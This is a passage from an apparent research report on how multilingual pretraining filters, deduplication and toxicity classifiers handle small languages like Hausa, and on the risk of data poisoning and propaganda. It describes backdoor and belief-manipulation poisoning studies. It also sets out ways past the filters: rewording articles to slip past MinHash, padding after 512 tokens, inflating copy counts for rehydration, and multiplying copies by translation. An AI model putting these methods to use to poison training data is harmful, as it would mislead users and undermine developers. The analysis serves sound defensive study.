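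The evidence that the classifier works is thinner for smaller languages. For the languages ranked 21st to 100th by amount of text, Sabolčec and colleagues checked a handful to see whether the classifier scored AI-written encyclopedia entries higher than web pages. It did, even in Basque before it had been trained on any Basque text. Beyond the top 100, they compared its scores with those of three language models. The scores nearly always agreed to some extent, with exceptions in Asháninka, a language of Peru, and Hote, a language of Papua New Guinea. But two systems that both handle a language poorly can agree for bad reasons, such as both giving higher scores to tidy formatting. The classifier also gave lower scores in languages it had not been trained on, so a single cutoff for all languages would discard more of the text in small ones. The team avoided this by keeping the top-scoring 10%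 of text in each language.

A different approach does without examples of good text. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, describe a dataset in 2,282 languages that they cleaned by removing outliers. They measured eight features of each document, including its length, repetition, share of stop words and language-identification confidence. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then splits the documents at random, again and again, and records how many splits it takes to separate each one from the rest. The anomaly score is

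φ = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits the document needed and *c* the number expected for a dataset of that size. An unusual document needs few splits, so its score is close to 1, and the pipeline removes it.

This works only if most of the corpus is good. In FineWeb2's Gilaki corpus, which was still mostly mislabelled after the repairs, the real Gilaki text could be the anomaly. Also, one of the eight features is useless for most small languages. It measures how predictable a text is to a small model trained on that language's Wikipedia, and Shen and colleagues assign a fixed value of 500 where they have no such model. Wikipedia has editions in only a few hundred languages, so every document in most of the 2,282 languages gets the same value.

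### Quality scores and truth

All of these classifiers measure how closely a page resembles useful prose, not whether it is true or why somebody wrote it. A false account of a massacre, written in a calm tone with dates and section headings, would probably score higher than an eyewitness's angry, misspelled blog post because it looks more like an encyclopedia article. A toxicity filter would not catch the false account, since it contains no abuse.

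Turki and colleagues could not tell whether their classifier had learned to recognize meaning or formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia pages. Most classifiers of this kind also learn from an easy contrast, because their examples of bad text are random web pages full of advertisements and menus. To make the task harder, they retrained theirs on pages that an earlier version had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which they describe as "fluent but low-utility text". This improved the results slightly in French and Spanish, but they applied it only to languages with more than 200,000 documents. The method also targets dull text, which does not include good propaganda.

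In small languages, where examples of good text are scarce, developers often use machine-made text instead. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a filter called SynRank in *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?* They machine-translated AI-written, textbook-style English articles into six languages and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the translations from raw web text. It scored an F1 of 99.3% in Swahili, which they read as a sign that clean text is easy to recognise. The score could equally mean that the classifier recognises machine translation, though they added some high-scoring real pages in a second round of training to reduce that risk.

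If so, the filter would give high scores to articles that an attacker generates with a language model and translates by machine, since it learned to score such text highly. None of these studies scored actual propaganda, so this remains an inference, but the experiment would be easy to run.

The classifiers of Messmer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues read only the first 512 tokens of a page, so an attacker could open a page with good text and put anything after it. The limit covers fewer words in many small languages because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split their words into more tokens. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma model, Penedo and colleagues counted 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.8 in Swahili and 3.5 in Telugu. At those rates, 512 tokens would cover about 390 words of English but only 146 of Telugu.

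Keeping a fixed share of each language also means that a page competes only with other pages in its own language. Suppose a language has 10,000 documents and a propagandist adds 500 well-structured articles, just under 5% of the new total. If the filter keeps the top tenth and all 500 are in it, they make up 48% of the 1,050 documents that remain. All 500 could also pass the filter in Russian, but there they would be a tiny share of some 70 million documents. A developer would probably keep far more than a tenth of such a small corpus. At the 56% that Messmer and colleagues kept for Arabic, the propagandist's share would be 8.5%.

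### Whether cleaner text makes a better model

Text quality may matter less in small languages than the effort spent on filtering would suggest. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) describes EusCrawl, a Basque corpus collected from hand-picked websites. Native speakers rated 66% of its documents as high-quality, compared with less than a third in two filtered Common Crawl corpora of similar size. Yet models trained on each of the three did about equally well on language-understanding tasks. The researchers suggested that the amount of text and the range of topics may matter more than quality.

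That study used an older kind of model that only classifies text. Zhu and colleagues provide a newer comparison using models that generate text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on three versions of the same web corpus: unfiltered, cleaned with rules that experts had written and checked, and filtered to the same size with SynRank. For each language, the table gives the average of their four benchmark scores and their rating of how much text the corpus has in that language.

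| Language | Amount of text | Unfiltered | Expert rules | SynRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | high | 39.4 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Turkish | high | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Chinese | middle | 35.1 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Vietnamese | middle | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| Thai | low | 36.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | low | 35.2 | 34.6 | 35.3 |

Cleaning helped most in Indonesian and not at all in Thai or Swahili, which fits the Basque result. But the Thai corpus was already fairly clean, so the expert rules removed only about a tenth of it. The Swahili models trained on half as many tokens as the others and scored between 24% and 26% on the hardest benchmark, where guessing gets about 25%, so those scores can't show whether the training text was good. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that SynRank raised scores on this benchmark in all six languages, but most of those scores were also close to chance.

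In FineWeb2, however, a stricter confidence cutoff for language identification clearly improved Swahili models. It is therefore unclear whether the Basque finding holds for current models. The answer may depend on whether a filter removes text in the wrong language or text of poor quality.

For poisoning, the benchmarks are the bigger problem. Developers choose filters by benchmark scores, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure bias. Training on a well-written false article may even raise a model's reading-comprehension score. If cleaning a Hausa corpus brings no visible gain, a laboratory has little commercial reason to pay for it.

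### How MinHash finds near-copies

Deduplication can stop an attacker from publishing one text many times, which makes it potentially more useful against propaganda than any quality filter. FineWeb2 uses a method called MinHash, which finds similar documents without comparing every pair in full:

1. List every run of five consecutive words in a document.
2. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input, and keep only the smallest number. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions.
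3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight.
4. Treat two documents as a match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.

The pipeline then groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

Let *s* be the similarity of two documents, meaning the number of five-word runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. The chance that they have the same smallest number under one hash function is exactly *s*. The chance that all eight numbers in a bucket agree is *s*⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 buckets is

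P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% |

The method catches light edits but misses heavier ones. Each changed word breaks up to five runs, so a few changes can move an article from one row of the table to another. Replacing about one word in 43 at random lowers the similarity to 0.8, and replacing one in 13 lowers it to 0.5. A language model can rewrite an article that much in seconds, in English as easily as in Hausa.

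Large batches of rewritten articles are harder to hide from duplicate removal. Forty versions of one article form 780 pairs, and if each pair has a 5% chance of matching, about 39 pairs will match. A program that links these matches into clusters would remove many of the versions. To avoid this, the attacker would have to rewrite each version more thoroughly, which language models have also made easier.

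### Borrowed word segmenters

MinHash and most of the quality rules depend on knowing where words begin and end. Spaces are a good guide in Hausa, but Thai, Khmer, Burmese and several other languages don't put spaces between words, so their text needs a segmenter, a program that divides text into words.

Most languages have no segmenter of their own, so Penedo and colleagues arranged the languages in family trees and assigned each language that lacked one the segmenter of its closest relative with the same script. Sicilian, for instance, got the Italian segmenter. Languages with no suitable relative got a general-purpose segmenter if they used Latin or Cyrillic letters, and otherwise the segmenter of the largest language with the same script. Shan, which is spoken in Myanmar, is related to Thai but written in a form of the Burmese script. Under these rules it would get the Burmese segmenter,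 even though it is unrelated to Burmese.

A bad segmenter can make the pipeline miss near-copies or delete originals. If it treats whole phrases as single words, a run of five "words" may span several sentences, so one small edit stops a large part of the text from matching and near-copies survive. If it cuts words into single letters or syllables, unrelated documents share many runs, and the pipeline may delete originals as copies. Penedo and colleagues did not measure how often either error happens. The problem should be small for languages that put spaces between words, which include most African languages in Latin script.

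### Translations and the limits of deduplication

FineWeb2 checks for duplicates only within each language, so it never compares an article with its translation. MinHash would miss the pair even if the pipeline compared all languages at once, because the two texts share almost no five-word sequences.

A propagandist can get more copies of a text past duplicate removal by translating it, although this is an inference that Penedo and colleagues did not test. Forty copies of an English article are reduced to one, but translations into forty languages all remain because each is new to its own language's corpus. This would suit the Pravda network, which translates its articles in bulk. Whether the forty translations would influence a model more than one English document depends on how much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others.

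Penedo and colleagues found that the benefit of deduplication varied a lot between languages "without any discernable relationship to the language's resource level". This counts against the hypothesis that every curation step gets weaker as languages get smaller, but their step-by-step results cover only six languages, none of them low-resource. The table shows how many points each step added to the average benchmark score of models trained on 350 billion tokens.

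| Language | Deduplication | Quality rules | Rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | +1.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Turkish | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Arabic | +0.4 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Thai | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| French | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.7 |

Deduplication helped neither French nor Thai, although French has far more text. The quality rules helped in all six languages. We can't tell from the table what happens in Hausa, and benchmark gains are also an indirect measure of how many copies the program detected.

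### Rehydration

The last column refers to a step that partly reverses deduplication. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each surviving document originally had, and found that the share of documents their quality rules removed varied with that number. In French, the rules removed an above-average share of pages that appeared only once and of the most heavily copied pages, which tend to be boilerplate. The rules removed the smallest share of pages with a moderate number of copies. Most other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern.

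They therefore proposed repeating the moderately copied pages during training, which they call rehydration. Documents in the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times, those in groups with an above-average removal rate appear once, and the rest appear between one and ten times. Messmer, Turki, Sabolčec and their colleagues all used this scheme in their experiments.

Rehydration uses copying as a sign of quality, which an attacker can fake. If somebody posts the same Hausa article on a few websites, deduplication reduces it to one document, but rehydration may then include that document ten times in the training data. An honest local report that nobody reprinted would probably appear once. Smaller corpora tend to have smaller clusters of duplicates, so the number of copies that rehydration repeats most is probably lower in a small language and easier to reach. An attacker could estimate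 that number, because Penedo and colleagues published both the copy counts and the corpus before filtering. No laboratory has said whether it rehydrates the data for its frontier models.

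## Toxicity classifiers and the languages they cover

If the Hausa article passes the quality filter, it may then go through a toxicity filter, which removes abusive, hateful or sexual text. Some of these filters are word lists, which flag any text that contains a listed term. Others are classifiers trained on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The classifier gives each new text a toxicity score, and the developer discards any text that scores above a chosen cutoff.

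Researchers don't agree on what counts as toxic. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, include profanity and any language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group, but other definitions cover mere rudeness. The choice of classifier also greatly affects which text gets flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three classifiers on the same English sentences from Common Crawl. Perspective API, a free service from Google, flagged 459 of them, and the other two flagged 2,155 and 2,649. Only 36% of the 2,649 were also among the 2,155.

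If nobody has built a toxicity filter for a small language, all the abusive text in that language stays in the data. A filter that works badly may miss abuse, delete harmless pages, or both.

### Nine languages out of 1,811

The clearest example of missing filters is the Swiss open model Apertus. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training it on text in 1,811 languages. They built toxicity classifiers for nine: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. They built each one as follows:

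1. Take texts that already have ratings for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence and abuse. Count a text as toxic if it scores above zero on any of them. (For Chinese, the team added comments labelled for sexual toxicity.)
2. Discard harmless examples until half of the texts are toxic.
3. Turn each text into an embedding with XLM-RoBERTa, the model that Messmer and colleagues used for their quality classifiers.
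4. Train a small neural network to separate toxic from harmless embeddings, and keep the version that does best on a tenth of the data held back for testing.
5. Score the web pages in that language and remove the 5% with the highest scores.

Only the first step, labelling text, is hard to repeat in other languages. XLM-RoBERTa already covers about 100 languages, including Hausa and Amharic, so Hausa lacks only the labelled text needed to train a toxicity classifier.

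The nine languages include French and Spanish but not Russian or Japanese, which have more pages in Common Crawl. The Apertus team applied neither quality nor toxicity filters beyond the 20 largest languages, on the grounds that the amount of text drops off quickly after that. This can't be the whole explanation, since for most of the training they used only a random third of the text in the smaller languages, to keep it in proportion to the filtered text in the large ones. A toxicity classifier could have helped choose which two thirds to drop, whereas random sampling reduces the amount of abusive text but not its share.

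Removing a fixed 5% is also a crude rule. If 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four of every five pages removed are harmless, and if 20% are toxic, at least three quarters of the toxic pages stay in. A share as high as 20% is plausible for raw web text. When Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) built *MADLAD-400*, a corpus of web text in 419 languages, they removed every Chinese document that contained a phrase typical of pornography, which cut the number of Chinese documents by 17% and the size of the files by 56%.

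A quality filter is no substitute for a toxicity classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, and it removed 15% of the sentences they tested but less than 10% of those that other tools had flagged as toxic. Another filter, trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore left text with a higher share of flagged sentences than the original.

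It is unclear how far the Apertus example applies to frontier models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found no mention of filtering harmful pretraining text in those for Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. These reports date from 2023 and 2024, and a laboratory may well filter its data without saying so. Apertus stands out mainly because its team published enough detail for outsiders to count the languages its toxicity filtering covers.

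### Why word lists fail

A word list needs no labelled examples, so it is the easiest way to cover many languages. In 2022 Meta's NLLB translation project released lists for 200 languages, mostly translated from English. Half of the lists have 143 entries or fewer.

The project took English comments that people had rated as toxic or harmless, machine-translated them into the other languages, and tested the term lists on them. A comment counted as flagged if it contained at least one listed term.

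| Language | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 6.6% |
| French | 64% | 6.7% |
| Average over languages with fairly good translations | 23% | 2.6% |

On average across languages, the list missed more than three quarters of the toxic comments. Its average F1 score was 29, compared with 67 in English and 22 for random guessing. Hindi, Kannada and Telugu had some of the lowest scores, partly because the program had trouble finding word boundaries in their scripts. The test probably exaggerates the gap, since machine translation can soften an insult or replace it with a word no native speaker would use.

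Flagging even a small share of harmless comments can remove a lot of harmless text, because it is much more common than toxic text. In the test, about 14% of the comments were toxic. If only 1% were, the English list would flag about nine harmless comments for every toxic one, and the average list would flag about eleven. A developer who filtered with these lists would therefore remove mostly harmless text in any language, but in English the filter would also remove most of the abuse.

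Kudugunta and colleagues tried the NLLB toxicity lists on translated sentence pairs, flagging pairs with a toxic term on only one side. The lists flagged more than 3% of the documents in each of 40 languages, including Hausa, Amharic and English. When the researchers looked more closely, they found a lot of pornography in the Chinese and Korean data, but in most of the other languages the lists had caught harmless words spelled like offensive ones.

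The lists also included religious vocabulary such as "kafir" (unbeliever), "mercy" and "purity". This was a problem in Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian, where some of the data came from translations of the Qur'an. The researchers concluded that in most cases the lists were unusable for their purposes.

A small language's web corpus often consists largely of scripture, so a word list that flags common religious words could do more damage there by removing much of the text a model has to learn from. Nobody has measured this for FineWeb2, but the NLLB researchers found it necessary to subtract the share of terms flagged in the Bible when they compared toxicity across languages.

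### Borrowing a classifier from English

To classify text in a language that has no labelled examples, developers can translate it into English and run an English classifier on the translation. They can also use embeddings that place sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language, so that a classifier trained on English examples also works on Hausa sentences.

Researchers usually compare toxicity classifiers by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

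*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested translating text into English and then classifying it, using human-written, human-labelled texts in 17 languages. It compared this method with classifiers that read the original language but were trained on a different kind of text, such as one trained on French social media posts and tested on French video comments. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best of these classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. Seven languages had a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test, and translation beat that classifier in only three of them.

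These results are encouraging for languages like Hausa, which rarely have their own classifier, but translation had a larger advantage in languages with more web text and better translation systems. Even Amharic, the smallest language in the test, has far more text than most languages in FineWeb2. The translation systems included GPT-4o and several small open models, so current systems would probably do better. Chat models also sometimes refuse to translate abusive text, which is the text a toxicity filter is meant to catch. Bell and colleagues largely solved this by training a model further on translation, but it then detected toxicity less accurately in some smaller languages.

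Translating web pages from small languages into English takes little compute. At the speed Sabolčec and colleagues reached, a single chip could translate all of FineWeb2's Amharic documents in less than three days.

Alastruey and colleagues built OmniTOX, a Meta classifier that accepts text in about 1,600 languages, by putting a small network on top of a large embedding model. Training the network takes about five minutes. The researchers had labelled data for 30 languages, with more than 10,000 sentences each for English and Spanish and roughly 900 to 1,500 for each of the others. Across those 30 languages, OmniTOX's ROC AUC averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

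A simpler version averaged 0.82 when trained only on English and Spanish and 0.85 when trained on all 30 languages, so about a thousand labelled sentences per language added only 0.03. This suggests that a classifier can work tolerably well in a language for which it has no labelled examples. But the embedding model may represent languages with little text poorly, and nobody has tested OmniTOX on the other 1,570 or so languages. The scores for individual languages are also imprecise, because most of the 30 had only 137 to 245 test sentences.

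A classifier with an ROC AUC of 0.86 would perform worse in a pipeline than that figure suggests. Suppose that 1% of texts are toxic, that the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer removes the highest-scoring 5% of texts, as the Apertus team did.

| ROC AUC | Toxic texts removed |
|---|---|
| 0.66 (OmniTOX's worst language) | 15% |
| 0.82 (average when trained on English and Spanish) | 35% |
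| 0.86 (OmniTOX's average) | 44% |
| 0.97 (OmniTOX's best language) | 84% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the example shows that a filter using the same cutoff for every language could remove most of the abuse in one and almost none in another, a difference that an average wouldn't reveal. OmniTOX also classifies single sentences, so a developer would have to decide how many toxic sentences are enough to discard a page.

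*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes several problems that these tests largely leave out. Classifiers are less reliable when people in multilingual communities mix languages within a sentence or write one language in another's script. Classifiers carried over from English can also miss slang in small languages and mistake harmless dialect for abuse. The survey doesn't put numbers on these errors, and it notes that researchers define toxicity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

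### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It covers 18 languages, has been free to use since 2017, and closes on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data. Google and DeepMind have both reported using it this way.

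The closure removes a free tool and a common standard for measuring toxicity in the 18 languages. Researchers will no longer be able to check earlier results by rescoring the same text. This was already difficult because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A laboratory that used the same cutoff in different years may therefore have removed very different amounts of text.

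The closure does not directly affect Hausa, which was never one of the 18 supported languages. Detoxify, the popular open alternative, covers only seven. Large laboratories can train their own classifiers, as the Apertus team did, so the closure mostly affects academic groups and small developers.

Perspective did not work equally well even in the languages it covered. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. This is only one word, and Jigsaw has updated the model since, but a filter with any sensible cutoff would have removed the English insult and kept the Hindi one. Developers could not have learned of this problem from Jigsaw's list of supported languages, which included Hindi.

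Hartmann and colleagues recommend that developers of any replacement for Perspective test every supported language and publish the results for each. They also want developers to disclose any language in which performance falls below a set threshold, because a single overall score hides the languages with the worst performance. By this standard, OmniTOX has usable evidence for 30 languages rather than 1,600.

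### Harmless text that filters remove

Toxicity filters also delete text that is not toxic, and minorities may lose the most. Hartmann and colleagues review earlier studies which found that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier too often flagged African-American English and slurs that minorities use among themselves, and missed much of the hatred aimed at these groups. Hartmann and colleagues can't say why, because Jigsaw never disclosed who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers received.

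In a more recent measurement, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl and found the people mentioned in them. They looked up each person's gender and origin, using "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African-Americans. They then applied several filters and counted how many mentions the filters removed.

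| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for Google's C4 corpus | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Most of these filters removed women more often than men, but they did not remove postcolonial people in particular. All four removed Western women most often, though for Perspective API the difference was tiny. This is partly because the filters worked as their developers intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women they removed was pornographic actor. The study counts the people a page mentions rather than the people who wrote it, and it does not cover dialects.

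The English study can't show how much harmless text a filter would remove in a small language. Dan and colleagues warn that filtering can remove too much text in minority language varieties, but they cite the same study as recent support. The closest evidence comes from Kudugunta and colleagues, who tried the NLLB lists and reported how much text they flagged, but not how much of that text was harmless.

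A language without a toxicity filter at least avoids this kind of loss. The Hausa text in Apertus contains whatever abuse was in FineWeb2, but no classifier has deleted Hausa poems or sermons by mistake. A small language may be better off with no filter than with one as inaccurate as the NLLB lists.

### What a perfect toxicity filter would let through

Even a flawless toxicity classifier for Hausa would do little to stop the attacker, because most propaganda is not abusive. A false report that a vaccine makes women infertile can be written in polite language, and so can a flattering profile of a general. Most text that someone might plant to create a backdoor or to change how a model portrays a company is not abusive either. A toxicity filter would let all of this through in English too, so the lack of one in Hausa gives the attacker no advantage.

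The gap in language coverage matters for propaganda that is itself abusive. These classifiers should catch an article that calls an ethnic group vermin and urges readers to drive it out, which may be the most dangerous kind of propaganda in a country close to civil war. A good English classifier would probably remove such an article, but the same article in Hausa would stay in the corpus. A careful writer could avoid the filter in either language by dropping the insults and hinting at the threat. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective systematically missed hatred that readers recognise only from background knowledge. The Apertus team has also published its classifiers, so anyone can test a draft against them.

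A toxicity filter can help propagandists. Classifiers sometimes label counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful claims) as hateful, so a filter may remove a page that quotes a slur to condemn it but keep a calmly worded denial of a massacre.

Abusive text can also harm users without any attacker. In a test by Dan and colleagues with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, models tended to produce more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. Unfiltered pretraining data could be one cause. Another could be that developers do most later safety training in English and other large languages. The test can't separate these two causes.

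Toxicity filters look for abuse, so for propaganda that isn't abusive, a missing filter is at most a sign that nobody has looked closely at the data. In most of its languages, OmniTOX used about a thousand labelled sentences, which a few native speakers could produce in weeks. A developer that has not paid for that has probably not paid anyone to check the Hausa corpus for false stories either.

Still, this is weak evidence of neglect, because some developers leave toxic text in on purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta's Llama 3 team flagged toxic text but did not remove it. They also cite a 2024 study in which models trained on filtered data became worse at recognising toxicity.

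## Poisoning experiments and what they imply for small languages

A false but fluent article can pass every filter described so far, whether it is in Hausa or English. The third premise is that such text changes a model's behavior once it is in the training data. Researchers have tested this by poisoning training data and examining the resulting models.

Researchers have studied both backdoors, which need a trigger such as an unusual string of characters, and belief manipulation, which changes what a model asserts or prefers whenever a topic comes up. A propagandist needs belief manipulation, because people who ask a chatbot about a war won't include a trigger in their question. The best-known results are about backdoors and don't necessarily apply to propaganda.

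The pretraining attacks described here all used mainly English text, so what they imply for Hausa is an inference.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. They trained three models for each configuration, 72 in total.

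The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to poison.

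The number of poisoned documents also determined whether the attack succeeded in two further tests. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

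The figure of 250 documents is often quoted without its limits. It comes from tests of one very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while frontier models are trained on many trillions.

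Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) came closer to that scale in *Gaperon*, training French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German, using 25,600 samples for each trigger and showing the models each sample once. The triggers worked in 89.6% to 99.3% of tests, most reliably in the largest model. Backdoors can therefore survive dilution in trillions of tokens, but 25,600 samples is about a hundred times 250, so the result doesn't show how few samples would be enough.

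### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive this stage. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of good answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

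| Behaviour planted in pretraining | Trigger | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | yes | persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating confidential instructions | yes | persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | yes | no measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or asserting a false fact | no | persisted |

The last row matters most for propaganda. The team wrote questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with answers that always favoured one side, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. They kept some questions out of training and used them to check whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. Poisoned models did so more often than clean ones, even after both stages of later training.

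But 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only for the gibberish attack, which persisted at 0.001%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the study of persistence to models trained to act on a computer.

Later training may also protect some languages less than others, because developers probably do most of it in English and other large languages. If this training works by overwriting poison with good examples, English examples may do less to overwrite poison in Hausa. That would be a weakness in small languages that no pretraining filter could repair, but none of these experiments tested for it.

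### From a web page to the training corpus

Souly, Zhang and their colleagues put poisoned text directly into the training data, but an outsider has to publish it on the web and hope that it ends up there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often that would happen for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated the posting by replacing existing comments with their own text in pages from a late-2025 crawl. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open English training dataset.

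| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages and may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. Deduplication removed none of the poisoned pages because it compares whole documents, and two pages with the same comment usually differ in everything else.

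An overall rate of 0.13% is low, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

That calculation combines two studies that are not quite comparable. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, most of which served the attack or set it up, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words on a page about something else. Two hundred and fifty such comments may well be too few for a backdoor.

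The 0.13% also doesn't apply to Hausa, because the pipeline keeps only English and a Hausa page would have almost no chance of passing. The 5.5% is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% of pages passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of those passed a quality filter. English makes up about 42% of Common Crawl, so the language filter probably removed little besides pages in other languages. Without that filter, and with everything else unchanged, the overall rate would rise from 0.13% to about 0.33%. A multilingual pipeline might let through more or less than that, depending on how well its rules suit each language.

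Graf and colleagues tried the same analysis on automatically placed advertisements and found that poisoning through them would fail, because the advertisement text that human readers see does not reach the extracted page.

### What the comments did to a model

The same team then trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They used 40 texts for each pair in training and held back 20 for testing. The score is how often the model gives a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. A clean model scores a little over 50%.

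The table shows how many points the poison added to the largest model's score before and after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of good answers.

| Share of training tokens poisoned | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the model was clearly biased, but tuning removed most of the effect. A hundred times more poison barely changed the remaining bias, and with 20 held-out texts per pair, a shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest poisoning rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, belief manipulation through pretraining would have little effect on a frontier model.

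The trend may not be reliable. The researchers tested the raw models in the same format as the poisoned text and the tuned models in a chat format, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues used other examples in later training and still measured a consistent bias in models several times larger. Together, the two studies don't establish how much of a planted preference reaches users.

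Both also measured probabilities for prepared sentences. A model can shift from 52% to 71% on such a test and still write a balanced paragraph when asked to compare Boeing with Airbus.

### Count or share

Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web in a lower-resource language, but this is a conjecture because they processed only English. Whether it is right depends on what in the training data affects a model's behavior.

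Suppose an attacker publishes *N* documents on a topic for which the training data holds *T* honest documents in the same language. If the number of documents decides, the attack succeeds when

*N* ≥ *N*₀

where *N*₀ is a fixed number, such as 250. If the share of text on the topic decides, it succeeds when

*N* / (*N* + *T*) ≥ *p*, which means *N* ≥ *pT* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose there are 100,000 honest articles about an election in English and 50 in Hausa, and an attacker needs to supply a tenth of the text about it.

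| What decides | Documents needed in English | Documents needed in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 250 | 250 |
| Share | about 11,100 | 6 |

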